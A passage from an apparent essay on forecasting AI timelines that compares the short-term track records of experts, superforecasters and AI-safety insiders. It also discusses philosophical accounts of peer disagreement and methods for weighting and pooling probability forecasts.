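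An exchange can succeed even if nobody changes their estimate. For example, a forecaster who expected to argue about algorithms might learn that the other side doubts how quickly companies will adopt AI, and can then address adoption in the next report. The forecaster should publish both sides' estimates from before and after the exchange, with the reason for every change. If new evidence brought the estimates closer together, the forecast should include it. When participants can't explain why they converged, their original, wider range of estimates probably better reflects what they know.

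Most of the 2023 questions resolve by 2030, so the institute can then compare the groups' short-term forecasts with what happened. If a group was right about 2030, it will still be unclear how much to trust its forecasts for 2100.

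## How insiders and outsiders have scored so far

Nobody can yet score a forecast of transformative AI in 2045, but enough of the shorter-range AI forecasts made since 2016 have resolved to compare the results. Most came from machine learning researchers, superforecasters and volunteers. Studies rarely ask which participants are insiders, so the evidence about insiders comes mainly from one survey of people with similar views and from forecasts that insiders graded themselves.

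### Scoring a probability

A common way to score yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. For a forecast of 80%,

score if the event happens = (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04

score if it does not = (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64

Forecasters average this over all their questions. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and Levermore (2023) points out that someone choosing probabilities at random would score about 0.33.

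The Brier score is a proper score, which means that people can expect to do best by giving the probability they really believe. If someone believes q and reports p, their expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A forecaster who believes an event has probability p but reports q has an expected Brier score of (p − q)² + p(1 − p), where lower is better. The last term doesn't depend on what they report, so their expected score is best when they report what they believe. Someone who believes 80% but says 100% to sound decisive worsens their expected score from 0.16 to 0.20.

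A score means little unless you know how hard the questions were, so the fairest comparisons are between people who answered the same ones. Scores can also reward the wrong habit for a long time. Sempere, in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, imagines a disaster with a 2% chance of happening each year. After 49 years without the disaster, a person who always said 0% has a perfect record and beats the person who correctly said 2%. The person who said 2% moves ahead only when the disaster happens. Sempere worries that people who forecast short-term events similarly learn to expect little change, and then bring that habit to forecasts about AI.

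### The persuasion tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

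The two groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probabilities they had given to four results that then occurred.

| Result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
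| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

The experts gave these results about two and a half times as much probability as the superforecasters did, but still put each one below 50%. If the Olympiad result is treated as a yes-or-no question, the experts get a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters get 0.95. Both are much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by forecasting 50%.

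On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters because they were more optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median expert had forecast $3.50 and the median superforecaster $4.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.60 million from experts and 0.32 million from superforecasters. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology. The AI experts may have done better because they understood AI, or because experts tend to be optimistic about their own subject and AI happened to move quickly.

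The four AI results may also be worth little more than one independent result, because better language models probably helped produce all of them. Forecasts from people who share errors have the same problem. The results don't show how insiders did either, because the published summary doesn't separately score the experts with effective altruist ties.

Individual participants failed to beat two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, which suits both methods. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation, but even the median did not clearly beat trend extrapolation. Scoring a plain trend line on the same questions would therefore help show whether a panel adds anything.

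The institute had hoped to learn whether accurate short-term forecasters held particular views about long-term risk. The correlations between accuracy and participants' risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so neither worried nor unworried forecasters can claim the better record. These results don't rule out a relationship between accuracy and beliefs about risk, because a score based on 38 questions depends a lot on luck, which pulls any measured correlation towards zero.

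### Milestones that arrived early

AI Impacts has asked machine learning researchers about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high school history essay. Levermore checked the 2016 forecasts in February 2023 and judged that AI had reached ten of the milestones, close to the nine or so that respondents had expected. Their median forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. The score would have been worse if every date had been 1.5 times closer (0.29) or 1.5 times further away (0.27).

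The respondents were better at predicting how many milestones AI would reach than which ones. Someone who also expected nine, but gave every milestone the same 28% chance, would have scored 0.22, almost as well as the respondents did. Levermore may have understated their skill, because he rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability on the questionnaire.

In 2022 AI Impacts put the same questions to a mostly new group of researchers, and their forecasts soon looked much worse. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached before the median forecast date. Respondents had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of being reached so early. Good forecasts of 32 milestones should produce about three such surprises at most. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and met five of the milestones, which respondents had expected to take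 between four and ten years.

Some respondents also didn't know what AI could already do. A poker program had beaten top professionals in 2019, yet the median forecast for that milestone was 2027. Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable, such as five years for a moderately hard task, whatever the current date. Between the two surveys, held six years apart, the median milestone date moved three years later. If he is right, the 2016 group was partly lucky that its usual delay matched the pace of progress over the next few years.

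Alexander found that no milestones in the 2022 forecasts had arrived late, but he was writing in 2023, before any of the median dates had passed, so a milestone could have been early but not late. Grading also takes judgement. For example, Alexander counted the high school essay as achieved and Levermore did not.

Most of these domain experts had no particular interest in AI safety, and their errors support Karnofsky's warning against relying only on AI researchers for forecasts.

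### Panel forecasts overtaken in 2026

Some forecasts from LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, have quickly proved wrong. In late 2025 the panel was asked what the best AI score would be on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

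A reader of the results pointed out that the test behind this jump of several years in a few weeks had only 15 problems at the time. GPT-5.2 had solved five, while several earlier models had solved one each and three between them. The experts' forecasts were still much too low, but a difference of two or three problems is weak evidence of how far AI had advanced.

In April and May 2026, LEAP asked about METR's time horizon, this time at 80% success. The best result when the survey opened was about an hour and a half. For the end of 2026, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, with more than seven months of the year left, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in less than three weeks AI had passed the public's forecast and come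 within half an hour of the other two.

The superforecasters were no longer the more cautious group on this measure. They expected AI to reach an eight-hour horizon in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, they had also raised their estimates of AI's effect on society by about twice as much as the experts had. A group's record from 2022 may therefore be a poor guide to its forecasts today.

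### The trial that surprised the experts

Experts have also expected too much of AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a METR trial in which 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on large software projects they knew well. The trial randomly allowed or barred AI use on each task. Experts and developers forecast how much AI would change completion times, and the developers estimated the effect again afterwards.

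| | Effect of AI on completion time |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 machine learning experts, forecast | 38% less |
| Developers, forecast | 24% less |
| Developers, estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| **Measured** | **19% more** |

The machine learning experts came from leading AI companies and universities, and the economics experts were mostly academics and doctoral students. Both groups had read a detailed description of the trial and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate answer. The payment formula was not a proper scoring rule, because payments could not fall below zero, but that can hardly explain an error of nearly 60 percentage points. Earlier experiments may have misled them, since some had found that AI greatly speeds up programmers on simple, artificial tasks.

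The developers had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they predicted the largest savings. But they misjudged its overall effect, and using the tools for weeks did not correct their mistake. Timeline forecasts that rely on AI company staff reporting how much faster they work could contain the same error.

The result has a wide margin of error, from 2% to 39% more time, and applies to experienced people working on code they knew well. To update it, METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the original developers 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have had no effect on how long either group took.

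METR (2026) considers even these figures unreliable. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30–50% said they had held back tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR thinks AI was likely helping developers more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

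The experts' forecast for the early 2025 trial was wrong, even though AI may save such developers time by now.

### How insiders' forecasts for 2025 turned out

The nearest thing to a scored group of insiders is the 421 people who took a survey forecasting what would happen in AI by the end of 2025. The AI Digest, a website about AI progress, recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half expected AI to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that this would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, describes such views as fairly common within the AI safety community, but holding them doesn't mean the respondents belong to that community.

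| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
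| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

The forecasts for benchmarks were good, with two almost exactly right and one too high. But they covered only about a year, and OpenAI's o3 model soon raised the starting scores to 24% on FrontierMath and 72% on SWE-bench Verified. The tournament's participants had to forecast about three years ahead, before ChatGPT was released. So the survey does not show that people with short timelines would have beaten the tournament's experts on the same questions.

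The forecasts were much less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. Respondents underestimated revenue by almost half and expected over three times as much public concern as there was. Their median forecasts gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three ratings rose. Those three forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time.

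Respondents who expected human-level machines after 2030 made slightly more accurate short-term forecasts than those who expected them by then, but the difference was not statistically significant. As in the tournament, neither side of the longer-term argument was clearly more accurate in the short term.

The authors of *AI 2027* have graded their own predictions, and found that events moved more slowly than their scenario. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that quantitative measures progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario placed n months after its publication in April 2025 would happen after

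n ÷ 0.65 months

The scenario describes AI going from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. Dividing those figures by 0.65 gives about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow down, so they moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The 65% depends on how they combined their predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they averaged within categories to keep those seven from dominating. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They chose the method that gave their scenario a lower score, which is reassuring because they were grading their own predictions.

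The individual results were uneven. The scenario predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the expected gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the faulty graph that titotal had criticised. The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on pace, though some were easy, and one described methods companies already used.

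The speed-up in AI research also fell behind the prediction, mainly because the authors had overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025. The AI Futures Project explains that METR's first trial had not yet come out. These insiders made much the same mistake as the economists and machine learning experts.

Overall, *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025. Its authors lengthened their timelines during that year, then shortened them again when 2025's slower pace proved a poor guide to the next year. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

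### Individual reputations

Kokotajlo's reputation also rests on an earlier forecast, the 2021 post *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says he got nearly all of it right. Two of the exceptions, American restrictions on chip exports to China and AI that could beat people at the board game Diplomacy, came sooner than he expected. That is an impressive record, but the praise comes from one of his co-authors. People also remember the post because it did well, and nobody has collected all the similar posts by insiders that did badly.

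Sempere points out that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another group of insiders, also failed to foresee the rise of large language models, despite having spent years thinking about advanced AI. Some of its researchers' views implied so little about near-term events that there was little to bet on, which made it hard to build a forecasting record on those views.

A track record is more useful if it shows which topics a forecaster predicts well and which badly. In *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, Brundage (2018) reported a Brier score of 0.22 for a year of forecasts about AI. He did best when he knew the subject well and could extrapolate numbers, and worse when he relied on conversations with a few optimistic experts or on a sense that a field was fashionable. Forecasters who rely on a few confident colleagues could easily make the same mistake.

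### From short-term scores to long-term forecasts

These records give the most support to people who expect AI to keep improving on tests. Most groups underestimated benchmark scores, and the survey respondents with short timelines came closest, though on easier questions. This counts against sceptical arguments that depend on benchmark scores stalling soon. The records are much less clear about how AI affects work and the economy. Forecasters underestimated AI revenue and overestimated how much AI would help experienced developers, and no group has done well on both. None of the groups has shown that it can predict how much higher test scores will speed up research, which matters for any timeline that depends on that step.

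No study has put the same AI questions to identified insiders, other domain experts and superforecasters, so ranking the three would mean comparing scores from different questions and years. Forecasters under the same label also differ. Sempere's group, Samotsvety, expects more transformative change from AI than the superforecasters in the tournament did. Even a crowd with a good general record may find AI harder to forecast. Alexander cites an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, in which the site's margin over a simple statistical rule was only about 70% as large on the 56 AI questions as on all the questions.

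Evidence from other subjects is of limited help with forecasts that look decades ahead. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who led the research on superforecasters, found that the accuracy of experts' political and economic predictions fell towards chance about five years ahead. A later study of slow-moving political changes over 25 years reported a Brier score of 0.07, which Sempere thinks is not bad. But if only 8% of the changes in such a study happened, someone who gave each one an 8% chance would also score about 0.07. Without knowing how often the changes happened, a reader can't tell whether the score reflects skill or just the fact that most things stay the same.

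The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he does, the experts will score 0.83 and the superforecasters 0.98. If he doesn't, both groups will score below 0.01, so the question will hardly distinguish between them. The tournament's main timeline forecasts will take much longer to check. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a median date for advanced AI of 2060 among superforecasters and 2046 among domain experts, only nine of whom answered.

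## Deciding how far to move the forecast

A forecaster who has gathered reviews, survey answers and rival probabilities still has to decide how much to change the forecast. Someone who gives a 70% chance that AI will automate AI research by 2035, and then hears 30% from a well-informed economist, could stay at 70%, move to 50% or adopt the economist's figure. Philosophers have argued about this kind of choice for more than twenty years, mainly over whether the forecaster may use the reasoning behind the 70% to judge the economist.

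### Equal weight

In *Reflection and Disagreement*, the philosopher Elga (2007) argues that people should give a peer's opinion the same weight as their own. A peer is someone they consider as likely as themselves to be right when the two disagree. Elga imagines two friends who judge a long series of horse races by eye and never learn the official results. Suppose that each time they disagreed, one friend could reasonably be 70% confident of being right. After a hundred disagreements, that friend could conclude that their own judgment had been right about seventy times and was clearly better. Elga finds this absurd, because the friend's only evidence would be that the two had disagreed.

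Elga's exact rule also covers people who are not peers. After a disagreement, a forecaster's confidence that they are right should equal the probability they would have given beforehand to being right if such a disagreement arose. That earlier estimate must leave out their own detailed reasoning on the question, but it can take the circumstances into account, so a forecaster can discount a reviewer who had only an hour to read a long report. A forecaster who would have expected the economist to be right in two out of three disagreements about growth should be two-thirds confident that the economist is right in this one.

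Critics object that this rule would leave people with no opinions on anything controversial. Elga replies with the example of Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. They also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, and Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right about it, so Beth is not her peer on the subject.

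This reply makes it too easy for insiders to ignore outsiders. An insider can set aside their own reasoning about 2035 and still believe that the economist is wrong about benchmarks, scaling and how quickly companies adopt AI. If the economist seems wrong often enough on related questions, then under Elga's rule, the insider should become more confident when the economist disagrees. The economist can treat the insider the same way, and both will then behave like members of an echo chamber. They can avoid this by rating each other only on questions whose answers they both accept, such as forecasts that have already resolved.

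### The evidence still counts

Kelly (2011), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that splitting the difference ignores the evidence the two people were arguing about. A weather forecaster's opinion is evidence of rain, just as red litmus paper is evidence of acid, because each is a reliable sign. Kelly sees no reason why only opinions should count. On his "total evidence view", what people should believe depends on both opinions and the other evidence.

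In his main example, a mathematician working alone proves a famous conjecture and is practically certain of it. She shows the proof to one colleague after another, keeping their judgments independent, and they all call it unsound. The proof is correct, but after so many rejections it would be unreasonable for her to stay practically certain. Even the first rejection should make her slightly less confident. As more peers give their opinions, those opinions gain weight relative to the original evidence.

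Philosophers use the term "higher-order evidence" for signs that someone may have misjudged the evidence. Examples in *More hope for conciliationism* include learning about a common mental bias and discovering that one has taken a drug that distorts reasoning.

No timeline forecast rests on anything as strong as a proof, so even on Kelly's view, several careful, independent dissenters should move the forecast noticeably. Kelly also thinks people can sometimes read the same evidence slightly differently and both be reasonable. If so, two forecasters with medians of 2036 and 2038 may not need to settle their difference.

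Kelly's view is more plausible than always splitting the difference, but it is harder to apply. He gives no formula for weighing evidence against opinions, and a forecaster who overestimates the strength of the evidence will also overestimate how much it outweighs the critics' opinions.

### Judging critics without assuming they are wrong

In *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, Christensen argues that people should not rely on the reasoning behind their own view when deciding how seriously to take someone who disagrees with it. He calls this principle Independence. Without it, anyone could dismiss a whole field of experts by saying, "I'm right, so they must be wrong."

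Two of his examples show what the principle allows. In the first, two friends with equally good records work out their shares of a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45, and each should now think the two answers about equally likely. In the second, one friend does the sum on paper, repeats it on a calculator and checks it several ways before the other announces $45. She can stay confident in $43, because two people who had both been so careful would almost never disagree, and she knows she isn't joking or confused but can't be as sure about her friend. This argument relies on how carefully she worked, and she could have made it before seeing the bill.

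A forecaster may therefore say, "Two people checked my code and I tested extreme inputs," but saying "My model gives 2031, so the critic who says 2060 has misunderstood it" would break the principle. Careful checking helps much less with a timeline than with a restaurant bill. It can confirm the arithmetic, but most critics dispute the assumptions.

Christensen points out in reply to Kelly that responding properly to a disagreement corrects for only one piece of evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 20%. Two people who start at 70% and 90% and compromise on 80% are still badly wrong. An insider and an outsider who settle on 2045 may similarly have averaged two bad models, so they should fix any known faults in those models before they compromise.

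Philosophers haven't settled the matter. *Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) offers counterexamples to Christensen's principle and proposes a revised version. Christensen told the interview magazine 3:16am that he was less confident in his general position because so many good philosophers reject it, but he suspected that he was still a bit more confident than the position allows.

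Deciding how much weight to give each reviewer before learning their opinions is a useful precaution, and it does not require a forecaster to choose between these theories.

### Saying one number and acting on another

Members of the effective altruist and rationalist communities debate this in more practical terms. Some want people to state their independent impressions even when they expect others to be more accurate, because a group learns little from members who repeat each other. Forming their own views also helps people see what new evidence changes. Others point out that nobody has time to work out everything alone, that specialists know things outsiders don't, and that combined forecasts usually beat individual ones. Reasoning from first principles can also lead to conclusions that are logical but impractical.

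Both sides are right about different uses of a forecast. People should contribute their independent impression to a group and base their own decisions on their all-things-considered view. Suppose three forecasters have independent impressions of 2030, 2040 and 2050, which average 2040. They speak in that order, and each later speaker moves halfway towards the average of the dates already given. They say 2030, 2035 and about 2041, which average roughly 2035. The first speaker's view has been counted several times, so the group's date is about five years earlier than the average of its members' independent impressions.

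The two views are hard to keep separate. A commenter on Clarke's 2022 post warned that they blend together over time, which is a good reason to write down the independent impression and date it.

Another commenter pointed out that people use "deferring" to mean different things. Someone at 70% who hears 60% from a colleague could adopt the 60%, which is deference in the strict sense. They could also move part of the way, perhaps to 65%. Or they could treat the 60% as new evidence in favour and become more confident. If the colleague started from 50% and had completely separate evidence, multiplying the odds would give 78%. A forecaster who reports having "updated on" someone's view hasn't said which of these they did.

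### Why people move too little

People who already have an opinion usually give other people's opinions too little weight. Psychologists study this by asking someone for an estimate, showing them advice and letting them revise, a design Yaniv summarises as "decide-advice-revise". Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, named the tendency "egocentric discounting" and examined it in three studies. *Seeking advice* describes this tendency as the most consistent finding in research on how people use advice, and adds that averaging is usually the most successful strategy but people do it only some of the time.

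Yaniv (2012) reports that people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If that total were 30%, each of eight advisers would get less than 4%. If the forecaster's own opinion and the eight others were weighted equally, each adviser would get 11%, and the eight together would get 89%. A forecaster who recruits twelve reviewers may therefore move hardly any further than one who recruits three.

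One explanation is that people know the reasons for their own opinions but not for other people's. Written reviews should help with this, but a bare probability from a survey does not.

*Behavioural responses to advice contexts* defends discounting advice to some extent. Participants in advice experiments would earn more by taking more advice, but trusting people too easily outside the laboratory can do serious harm. The experiments also often use questions with known answers, such as how many calories an orange contains, and advisers on AI may have money or a reputation at stake. These are reasons to discount particular advisers, but they don't justify discounting everyone who disagrees.

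The finding is compatible with the heavy deference Clarke found among forum users. People without a timeline of their own may adopt a friend's, then discount all criticism of it as if they had worked out the date themselves.

### Carlsmith's reasons for staying near 5%

Carlsmith had estimated a 5% risk of catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070, and the superforecasters who reviewed his argument gave a median of 1%. He moved only a little towards them and, unlike most forecasters, explained why. He said that he had not found their written arguments very persuasive, that their record on long-range questions was less proven, and that he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people thought the risk was lower than he did.

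His judgement of the arguments is a good reason to reject particular objections, but a weaker reason to dismiss the 1%. As he noted, much of the skill in forecasting may lie in weighing each consideration, which is hard to put into writing, so a superforecaster could write a dull review and still have an accurate number. He was also judging the arguments with the same reasoning that had produced his 5%, which Christensen's principle warns against. He could have partly checked his judgement by asking someone with no stake to rate the reviews.

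Superforecasters have no proven record on events decades away, but neither does Carlsmith. That gives him a reason to trust both figures less, but no reason to stay with his own. The main disagreement was about whether people would contain the failures. Nobody has a relevant record on that, so he couldn't settle it by arguing that superforecasters had done badly on AI benchmarks.

He also gave a more specific reason not to defer on the last of his six premises, whether a permanent loss of human power would be a catastrophe. He considers this largely an ethical question. That is fair, but disagreement over ethics explains only a small part of the gap. His figures for the first five premises, which are about what will happen, multiply to 5.4% and theirs to 0.5%, a roughly tenfold difference.

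### What "I already expected that" implies

Carlsmith's remaining reason was that he had already allowed for disagreement. Someone who fully expected a result should hardly change their forecast when it arrives. But Carlsmith acknowledged that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have raised his estimate, lower numbers must reduce it. The size of the reduction depends on how likely he had thought each result was, and he had not written down a forecast beforehand. Looking back, he thought he would have considered lower numbers more likely than higher ones.

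An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose that similar or higher numbers would have moved him from 5% to 8%. As with a crux, his estimate before the reviews has to be the weighted average of the two possible later ones:

5% = (chance of lower numbers × estimate after lower numbers) + (chance of similar or higher numbers × 8%)

| Chance he had given to lower numbers | Estimate after seeing lower numbers |
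|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 75% | 4% |
| 90% | 4.7% |

Staying close to 5% would be right if he had been 90% sure of the result beforehand, but a serious mistake if he had thought it 50% likely. His memory of how sure he was is unreliable, because most results seem more predictable afterwards.

Carlsmith said that three things together had made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view: this result, the persuasion tournament, and the fact that markets and academic economists don't seem to expect explosive growth. He may have changed his view by about the right amount, but neither he nor his readers can check.

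### Predicting the reviews before reading them

Forecasters can avoid this problem by writing down, before they open the reviews, how likely most reviewers are to object if the forecast is right and how likely they are to object if it is wrong. The forecaster who gives a 70% chance that AI research will be automated by 2035 expects such a bold claim to attract objections either way, so they write down 60% if it is true and 80% if it is false.

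If most reviewers object,

chance the claim is true = (0.7 × 0.6) ÷ (0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 64%

If most do not,

chance the claim is true = (0.7 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 82%

The forecaster expected objections, so they lose only 6 points when objections come but would have gained 12 if most reviewers had agreed.

This exercise also tests the claim that critics would object to anything. A forecaster who believes this should write the same figure in both places, such as 80% and 80%, and then neither objections nor agreement will move the forecast from 70%. A forecaster who would raise the forecast after agreement must therefore be willing to lower it after objections.

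The 60% and 80% are guesses. Objections would reduce the forecast to 56% if the figures were 50% and 90%, but only to 69% if they were 70% and 75%. The forecaster should publish this range along with the 64%.

The prediction should be about the panel as a whole. If the forecaster applied the same two probabilities to each of twelve reviewers, as though their opinions were independent, and all twelve objected, the forecast would fall from 70% to 7%. Twelve objections rarely justify so large a drop, because many of them will be the same objection.

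More specific predictions are usually more informative. Suppose the forecaster gives a claim a 70% chance of being true and thinks reviewers might find an error that, once corrected, moves the model's date at least two years later. If the forecaster puts the chance of this at 10% if the claim is true and 40% if it is false, finding such an error would lower the forecast to 37%, and finding none would raise it to 78%. The forecaster also needs to define in advance what counts as an objection, such as a reviewer giving the claim less than a 50% chance. Otherwise, the forecaster will be tempted to count a lukewarm review as agreement.

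### Weighting insiders against outsiders

When two groups each supply a date, the forecaster can calculate the weights that would make the combined error as small as possible. Let A be the error variance of the insiders' average, B the variance of the outsiders' average and C their covariance, which measures how far the two averages tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the insiders get weight w,

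variance of the blend = w²A + (1 − w)²B + 2w(1 − w)C

This is smallest when

w = (B − C) ÷ (A + B − 2C)

For a hundred insiders whose errors have a correlation of 0.6, the variance of their average, A, is 0.604 times one insider's variance. Suppose five outsiders each have twice an insider's variance, and their errors have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of their average is then (2 ÷ 5) × (1 + 4 × 0.2), or 0.72 times one insider's variance.

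| | No shared error (C = 0) | Some shared error (C = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on insiders | 54% | 58% |
| Weight on outsiders | 46% | 42% |
| Variance of the blend | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Typical error, if one insider's is ten years | 5.7 years | 6.9 years |

Five fairly unreliable outsiders deserve nearly as much weight as a hundred insiders, because the insiders so often repeat each other's mistakes. The insiders alone would have a typical error of 7.8 years, and including the outsiders reduces it even when the two groups share some errors. If the insiders' average is 2032 and the outsiders' is 2045, the blended forecast is 2038 without shared error and 2037 with it, so shared error hardly changes the date, though it makes it less certain. If the shared error, C, were as high as 0.604, the outsiders would deserve no weight, which could happen if they had learned the subject from the insiders.

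The forecaster knows how many people are in each group, but has to guess the two correlations, the covariance and how much noisier the outsiders are. The formula assumes that neither group is biased towards early or late dates.

The result doesn't depend much on the exact weights. A 50–50 split would also give variances of 0.33 and 0.48, to two decimal places. Even if the outsiders' true variance were 2 instead of 0.72, a forecaster who used the 54–46 weights would do about as well as one who ignored the outsiders, assuming no shared error. It is therefore not worth arguing over whether insiders deserve 54% or 58%. It matters much more not to give outsiders a weight close to zero without a good reason.

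Forecasters who belong to one of the groups should also avoid counting themselves twice. Christensen notes that people can't use their own opinion as a check on their own reasoning. If a forecaster's personal date came from their model, averaging both dates with an outsider's counts the model twice.

Simon and Vasco tried a version of this weighting on three sources behind Karnofsky's 2021 forecast. They gave 65% of the weight to bio anchors, 30% to AI Impacts' 2016 survey and 5% to Davidson's semi-informative priors, based on how wide each source's distribution was. But a narrow distribution shows only that its author is confident, so this method can reward overconfidence. Davidson's report may have received only 5% because Davidson was honest about how little anyone knew.

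### Choosing a pooling rule

To combine probabilities instead of dates, the forecaster needs a pooling rule. The simplest is to average them, which turns Carlsmith's 5% and the superforecasters' 1% into 3%. Another is to average the log odds. The odds of a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p), and averaging their logarithms is the same as taking the geometric mean of the odds:

√[(0.05 ÷ 0.95) × (0.01 ÷ 0.99)] = 0.023

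These odds correspond to a probability of about 2.3%.

The choice of averaging method matters much more when people disagree strongly. Before their 2023 collaboration, the concerned group's median risk estimate was 25% and the sceptics' was 0.1%. Averaging these gives 12.6%, and averaging the log odds gives 1.8%. A simple average of small probabilities depends almost entirely on the largest one, so it suits a forecaster who thinks one side is probably right but doesn't know which. Averaging log odds gives more influence to someone who is nearly certain, and a single answer of exactly 0% would make the result 0% whatever anyone else thought.

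*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a paper from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends a related method, logarithmic pooling, for experts who have read the same evidence and reached different conclusions. For yes-or-no questions, it amounts to averaging the log odds. One advantage is that forecasters get the same answer whether they pool their views before or after updating on new shared evidence. Suppose two forecasters give a claim probabilities of 5% and 1%, then see news that is ten times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Averaging the log odds gives 18.7% in either order. Averaging the probabilities gives 23.6% if they pool first and 21.8% if they update first.

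Forecasts from experts with completely separate evidence need a different rule. Lohn describes two experts who give 15% and 20%, and who count everything that doesn't point to a catastrophe as evidence against one. A standard rule for independent evidence combines their forecasts into 4.2%, lower than either, because each expert adds new evidence against a catastrophe. The rule treats 50% as the neutral starting point, which is hard to justify for an unprecedented event. AI forecasters also share so much of their evidence that the rule would usually make them far too confident.

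The order in which forecasters consider opinions can also affect the final forecast. Wilson's *Disagreement, Equal Weight and Commutativity* raises this kind of problem for Elga's view. A forecaster at 50% who moves halfway towards a reviewer at 10%, then halfway towards one at 90%, ends at 60%. Reading the same reviews in the opposite order would leave them at 40%. Collecting all the answers and combining them in one step is safer.

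Pooling whole distributions raises the same issues. When Simon and Vasco averaged their three sources' probability curves using the weights above, they got a 19% chance of transformative AI by 2036. A formula that treated the sources as independent estimates of one date produced a much narrower distribution and gave 8%, as low as the most sceptical source's estimate. The two methods gave similar chances by 2100, at 74% and 77% respectively. Anyone who needs a plan ready by 2036 therefore needs to know which method produced the figure.

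### Weights based on performance

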